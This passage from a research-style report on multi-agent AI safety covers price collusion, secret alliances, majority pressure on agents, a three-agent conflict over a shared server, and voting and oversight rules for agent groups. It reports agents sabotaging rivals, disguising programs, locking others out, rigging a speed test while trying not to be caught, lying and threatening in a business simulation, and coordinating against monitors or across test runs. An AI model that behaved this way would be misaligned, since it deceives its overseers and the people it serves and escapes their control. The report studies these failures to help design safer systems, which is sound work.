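| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Across all the markets, mixing models made no significant difference. The results for individual pairs are also uncertain, because none remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Using all four models at once produced the clearest reduction.

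The effect of mixing models seems to depend on which models are involved. Gemini started with high prices, and both Gemini and Claude mostly stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds, so markets that contained Gemini tended to settle at a high price. GPT never stopped adjusting its price. Only 11 of the 100 markets with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

When two Gemini agents shared a market with two DeepSeek agents, the pairs did not behave like rival blocs. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, so DeepSeek took more of the profit, but the Gemini agents rarely responded to these lower prices once the market had settled. The sellers didn't know which models the others were running on, so this experiment can't show whether visible labels would have turned the two pairs against each other.

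Differences in AI sellers' goals and information may reduce collusion more than differences between their models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one left the markup almost unchanged at 21%, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed.

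Prices also fell as the number of sellers rose, from 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. Anthropic's agents colluded in larger groups, perhaps because they could agree on a price in words instead of inferring one from each other's behaviour.

An operator could therefore weaken a cartel by giving the agents different goals. But goals that differ too much could make them fight instead.

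### Private alliances against the rest

An alliance between some members of a group is closer to a faction than a cartel of all the sellers is. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied such alliances in two four-player games. One was a card game about bluffing. In the other, players collected apples and had to keep a river clean so that more would grow. They offered a player either a secret message channel or secret strategy tips, to share with a partner of its choice, and told it that this would be unfair to the others.

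Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without saying they were unfair, these two accepted between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the tool. In full games played by four small models, the allies coordinated against the other players and kept a lead in points.

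An alliance formed only if the partner also agreed, so one model that refused could prevent many alliances. GPT-4.1 always accepted the strategy tips but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always turned it down. When the prompt no longer told GPT-4.1 to maximise its points and survival, it accepted the tips only 14% of the time. Removing that instruction had no effect on the eight open-weight models.

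A private channel may have a smaller effect on agents that are supposed to work together. In *Colosseum* (2026), two members of a cooperative team had a private channel but no instructions to favour each other. The pair gained an advantage with 58% of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence of collusion because any advantage above zero counted, so about half of the models would probably have qualified by chance. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the share rose to 79%.

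Huang and colleagues saw alliances form without any offer or private channel. Agents A, B and C each needed a processor for ten hours, split into a stage of six hours and another of four, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. A went first and B was already next in line, so A could only help C.

A moved C forward in four of six trials, and sometimes explained that it was creating an ally. C moved A forward in four trials and B in the other two. When these favours were free, A and C tended to use up all the cheap hours, so B couldn't finish. When each favour cost $80, A stopped helping once it had finished its own work, and the alliance ended. The alliance lasted only while both members gained from it, so it was a coalition rather than a faction.

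### When the group sides with a mistake

A group can also do harm by uniting behind a mistake, even if none of its members gains. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, seven agents searched popular news outlets and three searched specialist sources to check whether a story was true. The story was false, but the agent that summarised their reports called it true in six of ten runs. The researchers suggest that it followed the majority, but in four of those six runs, more agents had judged the story false than true. The summarising agent may have given more weight to well-known outlets than to the number of agents on each side.

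A second experiment gives better evidence of majority pressure. Some agents had read customer reviews of a faulty phone and wanted to slow down its processor. Others were software engineers who had found the real cause, a bug. The moderator chose the wrong solution in six of eight runs when the first group had a majority of seven to three, but in only one of eight when the engineers had that majority. In four of the seven wrong decisions, the moderator had started on the engineers' side.

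A single agent with high status can have as much influence as a majority. In a medical experiment, one agent played a senior doctor who always recommended the wrong treatment. The final plan followed the doctor's advice in none of ten runs, but in all ten when the prompts for the last two agents described the doctor as highly experienced, even though the same prompts included a warning that authorities can be wrong.

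Huang and colleagues found that warnings and instructions to behave fairly often did not prevent these failures. In an experiment with five agents sharing a server, telling the agents to put the system first reduced overload but never eliminated it. The $80 fee worked better because it made the unwanted behaviour less profitable.

### Three agents and one server

The sellers in the pricing game could all profit from an agreement, but Anthropic's three copies couldn't all succeed, because each had been told to rewrite the same program in a different language. They began to sabotage one another, and some disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's work.

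Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on at the end.

Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

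Each agent in this experiment was the only one on its side. If three agents had been working on each language, they could have helped one another defend their version, or one of them might have persuaded the other two to negotiate. Anthropic did not test which was more likely.

### What came before a truce

In the runs that ended in a truce, the agents first realised that the others were following different instructions and were not simply hostile. They then explained the conflict in notes attached to the code or in shared files, and many apologised. They removed their malicious programs and asked a human to decide. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

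In some truces, the agents settled the dispute themselves instead of leaving the decision to a human. In several runs on Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. It won, and the other two gave up their assigned tasks. The contest ended the fighting, but the agents had chosen which instructions to abandon under rules that one of them had tilted in its own favour.

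More capable models did not reliably use less force, partly because they could lock out their rivals more quickly. In some runs, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 locked out their rivals, then restored their access and agreed on a truce. A model can therefore reach a truce in a high share of runs and still have used considerable force beforehand.

Anthropic suspects that a peaceful outcome also depends on whether an agent thinks about what the others want and how they will react, and whether it knows when to stop and ask a human. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what other agents wanted and how they would react. Training agents to stop and ask is difficult because developers also want them to be able to work for hours without supervision.

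A mediator may help agents that can't settle a dispute themselves. Huang and colleagues had three agents with conflicting cultural values plan a festival. For example, one wanted a large performance at midday, when another insisted on silence. A fourth agent summarised the discussion and scored how close the three were to a workable plan. Without mediation, only one of three runs reached the score that counted as agreement. When the fourth agent also suggested compromises, all three runs reached it, and they got most of the way there within the first few rounds. But the mediator was scoring its own success, and each version was run only three times.

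### Training agents to defer or to resist

Training agents to be more cooperative in order to prevent conflict could make collusion more likely, Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026. An agent that readily abandons its own task for the group's can be recruited into a harmful project as easily as a useful one. Developers already train agents to take orders from a coordinating agent, and OpenAI believes that such training helped to make its agents defer to one another during their unauthorised attack in July.

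Training agents to resist others has its own dangers. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared in a later model, Opus 4.8, when Anthropic left out this training and some business-specific training. Anderson also worries that an agent trained not to let others exploit it may hold on to its current goal more firmly, making it harder for people to correct.

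But Claude also formed illegal cartels after that training, so making agents more competitive doesn't necessarily stop them from colluding. A competitive agent may attack a rival when that benefits it, but fix prices with the rival if it would gain more that way. Developers therefore can't just look for a midpoint between deference and resistance, because the two aren't opposite ends of a single scale.

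Anderson expects that rewarding agents for their individual contributions would lead some to let others do the work, exaggerate their own part in it or hide their methods so that nobody could copy them. Adding an AI monitor to penalise bad behaviour may not solve this. If the behaviour still earns rewards when the monitor misses it, training may teach agents to hide it better or to collude against the monitor.

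Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in Anthropic's server experiment. But in August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies of the same model had used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs, which Anderson counts as collusion between agents that were meant to be independent. The two settings were very different, so the results may not reflect the same tendency. They do show that copies of a model that usually makes peace may still coordinate when they should act independently.

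## Which rules protect dissent without dividing the group?

In tests so far, the most reliable rules have made one agent responsible for a problem and put the group's standards in writing. Giving agents more chances to talk or to criticise each other has helped less. Researchers mostly tested these rules on groups without factions, so a designer who wants to protect a minority has to adapt what they found.

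### Charters and mediators

A charter is a set of written principles that agents receive in their prompts. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) tested a charter, alone and with a mediator, in a simulated state with 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1 played most of the roles, and each character had an invented life story with traumas, fears and topics that made it lose its temper. Over ten legislative sessions, the state faced a 40% budget shortfall and then a water shortage, with rumours that a council member was diverting water to allies.

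Software measured power-seeking by searching the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for self-serving or anti-democratic language, such as a proposal to ban the minority party from a debate. More severe language added more to the score. The charter called for legislators and the prime minister to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first.

| | Basic rules, free debate | Charter, free debate | Charter and mediator |
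|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Under the basic rules, one legislator threatened to "gut your districts' projects one by one" unless the others passed a bill. With the charter and the mediator, the group was less divided and made more decisions.

These results are weaker than they look, because the power-seeking score depends on wording. A legislator that has just read a charter about including minorities may just exclude them more politely. The researchers ran each version only a few times and don't report testing a mediator without a charter. They also gave the characters traumas that made them quarrelsome, so the rules may have calmed a conflict that ordinary coding agents wouldn't have.

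A mediator could do harm when one side is right. If agents 1, 2 and 3 say that a design loses orders and the other six deny it, the group needs to test the design, because a compromise might still lose orders.

### When agents make their own rules

In May 2026, the company Emergence AI described five simulated worlds in which agents wrote and voted on their own laws. Each world had ten agents, which could move around a town, earn and trade credits, and propose laws at a town hall (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, *Emergence World*, 2026). A proposal needed 70% approval to pass. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software let agents commit all three. Four of the worlds each ran on a single model. The fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini.

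The table uses the crime counts from the company's announcement, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The Claude world was peaceful, but its agents hardly ever disagreed. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, which Emergence AI calls a rubber-stamp dynamic. These figures don't show whether the group would have noticed a bad law. The Claude world also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when the records showed that it had some.

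The mixed world had more disagreement and much more disorder, but the company's paper and announcement give different figures. The paper reports 237 crimes and an approval rate close to gridlock, while the announcement reports 352 crimes and an approval rate in the healthy range. By the paper's count, two of the Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, so those two agents explain the disorder better than a conflict between model families does.

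The company says it ran each configuration several times with broadly the same results, but every figure comes from a single run. This limitation matters most for its claim that agents pick up their neighbours' habits. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one, but this compares only one run of each. The claim that Claude agents learned to commit crimes rests largely on three offences in 8,168 actions. Akkil says in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) that hugs and crimes both spread from agent to agent, but the company does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

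Agents at the town hall could vote to delete a member, and an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In a group of nine, a 70% threshold would let seven agents permanently silence the other two. A designer who wants to protect dissent should not give the group that power.

Agents may also fail to carry out or enforce their own laws. In the mixed world, the town hall approved a new agent and marked the proposal as implemented, but the agent never appeared. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents voted on their own rules but never proposed costly punishment, where an agent gives up something to penalise a rule-breaker. Costly punishment is a standard way to sustain cooperation, so a designer may have to enforce the rules.

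### Giving one agent the job

An agent can also keep quiet about a fault because it thinks that the fault is someone else's problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied it in teams of nine: a manager and eight coders, who could not message one another. (This is a different Srinivasan from the one who simulated a state.)

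In one task, the team wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught. In the other task, the team wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. The safety score for this task was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

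The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and set-up. Teams usually scored lower on safety than one agent working alone, but the size of the gap was hard to predict. With Mythos Preview, it was 59 percentage points on sepsis and 3 on news. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's score, averaged over the five models.

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News |
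|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Each helped unevenly on its own, and only the combination helped reliably, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap on the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help on either task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't help.

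The transcripts suggest why. Most coders tested only their own part, so only about 27% of ordinary teams' runs included an agent that noticed the program was missing sepsis patients. Some agents that noticed left the problem to someone else or explained it away. On sepsis, whether agents tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit, but only 6% of the document's benefit. The document seems to have made agents more cautious instead. These behaviours explained much less on news.

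Even in a faction, a problem may go unreported because each member expects another to report it. For example, agents 1, 2 and 3 may all see the shop lose an order and not report it.

The scores also reward caution, since a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, so a higher score doesn't always mean the team corrected a mistake. And every agent in these teams was supposed to work towards the same goals. In a divided group, an agent that can edit any file would be the first one a faction would want to control.

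### Leaders the group can replace

Electing the lead would let the group remove a lead that served only its own side. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested elections in a game about a shared stock that regrows, like fish in a lake. Most runs had four candidates, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, and four voters. The game lasted up to six rounds, ending early if the stock ran out. In each round, the candidates proposed policies, the voters chose one, all the agents privately decided how much to take, and then they discussed the result.

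Across 640 simulations, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. But the leaderless groups also had no candidates or written policies, so voting may not have caused all the difference. Groups with elected leaders also harvested 16.7% more and lasted 35.5% longer than groups with one fixed leader.

That second average combines good and bad fixed leaders. With GPT-4o and prompts that encouraged honesty, groups with a fixed leader who valued the group's reward harvested 221 units and lasted 5.8 rounds. Groups with elections harvested 179 and lasted 4.5, and groups with a fixed competitive leader harvested 101 and lasted 1.1. Elections can protect the group from a bad leader when the operator can't tell which agent will lead well, but they did worse than appointing a good leader.

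Losing an election did not silence a candidate. Faulkner and colleagues found no significant difference in how often other agents named competitive and cooperative candidates or invited them to speak, even though the cooperative candidates usually won and the competitive ones often got no votes. This is a modest point in favour of elections, because agents can mention a candidate or invite them to speak without being persuaded by them. The losers were also mostly the greedy candidates, so the group was probably right to reject their advice.

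Elections would protect a minority less well if agents voted by label. In a group of nine, six agents with the same label could elect one of their own every time, and the other three would have no more influence over the leader than if the operator had appointed it.

### Letting a disagreement stand

All of these rules are meant to produce a single decision. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep a disagreement visible when the agents can't settle it. In its "peer-to-peer deliberation" pattern, no agent is in charge and every agent can message every other. The designer gives each agent a different position to represent. As they talk, software measures how close they are to agreement and nudges them towards a compromise if they stall or polarise. If they still disagree, a human receives each agent's position and makes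 the decision.

In their example, three agents summarise the news about a climate summit. One stresses energy independence, another climate action, and the third raises the concerns of developing countries. A reader who needs to know what people disagree about learns more from these three positions than from one blended summary.

The researchers have not tested this proposal, and they leave the measure of agreement for later work. If it counts only public statements, an agent that hides its doubts will appear to agree. The nudges could then push the remaining dissenters to hide theirs too. The pattern also relies on agents keeping their assigned positions, which Sela's small models often failed to do.

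### A design for nine agents

Suppose the nine coding agents run on three models: agents 1 to 3 on the first, 4 to 6 on the second and 7 to 9 on the third. Agents 1 to 3 have seen a test in which the single large program lost orders. The operator could set five rules:

1. Every agent gives a private first answer.
2. Agents can't see one another's model names.
3. Any agent can file a minority report, which another agent has to answer.
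4. Each independent source has one vote.
5. A human decides if the group is deadlocked.

Experiments support some of these rules separately, but the combination is untested.

Before the discussion, each agent tells the software which design it prefers, why, and what it knows that the others may not. This stops agents from copying an early majority and brings out facts that nobody would have asked about. It also creates a record, so if agent 3 first opposes the single program and later votes for it, the operator can check whether the agent received new evidence in between or only faced pressure. Telling agents to be honest may help too, but it can't recover an objection that an agent has already abandoned.

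Agents' first answers can be badly wrong when the shared facts are misleading, and agents may feel bound by those answers if everyone can see them. The software should therefore publish the facts immediately but hide the first answers until after the vote.

Hiding model names removes the labels that were enough to create blocs in the voting games, but it also hides useful information. Agent 4 can't tell that agents 1, 2 and 3 are copies of the same model, so it may mistake their matching opinions for independent ones. If the software also changes every agent's name before each decision, the agents can't tell which of them gave a false alarm last week. If the names stay the same for months, agents can build reputations, but they can also form alliances.

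The minority report keeps the group from ignoring the lost orders. Agent 1 files the test, explains it, and says which result would make it withdraw its objection. The software then picks one agent on a different model, say agent 5, to rerun the test and reply within an hour. The software has to name one agent because eight readers may each leave the job to the others.

If all nine agents file reports and the software handles them one at a time, the vote takes place nine hours late. Allowing one report per model would reduce the delay to three hours, but agent 9 might then lose its turn to another copy of the same model with a weaker objection. Allowing one report for each new piece of evidence would be fairer, though someone would have to decide what counts as new.

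The fourth rule prevents agents from gaining votes by starting copies. Agents that share a model share a vote by default, so there are three votes no matter how many copies agents 1 to 3 start. The rule doesn't guarantee that a minority wins. If the other six agents all preferred the single program, agents 1 to 3 would lose six to three in a head count and two to one under this rule.

One vote per model can be too strict, because copies sometimes make different mistakes. If the errors of n agents have an average correlation of r, their combined judgment is worth about as much as that of

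n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. Three copies with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.15 votes, and with a correlation of 0.2, about 2.1. The operator could estimate r from past decisions that turned out well or badly. A bloc could try to lower its estimate by disagreeing on trivial matters, so the operator should use only important decisions. An agent with evidence of its own, such as a test that its copies haven't seen, may also deserve a separate vote.

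Three votes can easily end in a three-way tie. The agents could avoid this by ranking the options and choosing the one that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. The third option might be, for example, a single program with a separate service for orders.

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Small services | Separate order service | Single program |
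| 4–6 | Single program | Separate order service | Small services |
| 7–9 | Separate order service | Single program | Small services |

Each option is the first choice of one trio, but the separate order service beats both others by two votes to one. *AgentCity* (2026) cites an earlier study, GEDI, in which voting rules of this kind were more accurate than counting first choices, and better at bringing out minority preferences and coping with corrupted agents. But all the uncorrupted agents in that study voted sincerely. If agents 4 to 6 falsely rank the separate order service last, it loses to small services but still beats the single program, which beats small services. No option then beats both others, so one bloc has created a deadlock by lying about its second choice.

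The human decision is meant to end such deadlocks before they turn into a fight. The human should see the rankings, the private first answers and the result of agent 5's test. Each side should have the same word limit so that no bloc can win by writing more. The private first answers might show that agents 4 to 6 originally liked the compromise.

Sending deadlocks to a human gives a losing bloc a reason to cause one whenever it expects the human to take its side. It also takes up the human's time. If a group makes 40 decisions a week and deadlocks on one in ten, the human has four to settle, but a company with 500 such groups has 2,000. Akkil and colleagues argue that human review of every action can't keep up with large numbers of agents, and frequent deadlocks would create the same problem. While they wait, the agents could continue with whichever option is easiest to undo. A bloc that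 prefers this option would gain from every delay, so the operator should track who causes the deadlocks and how often the human ends up agreeing with them.
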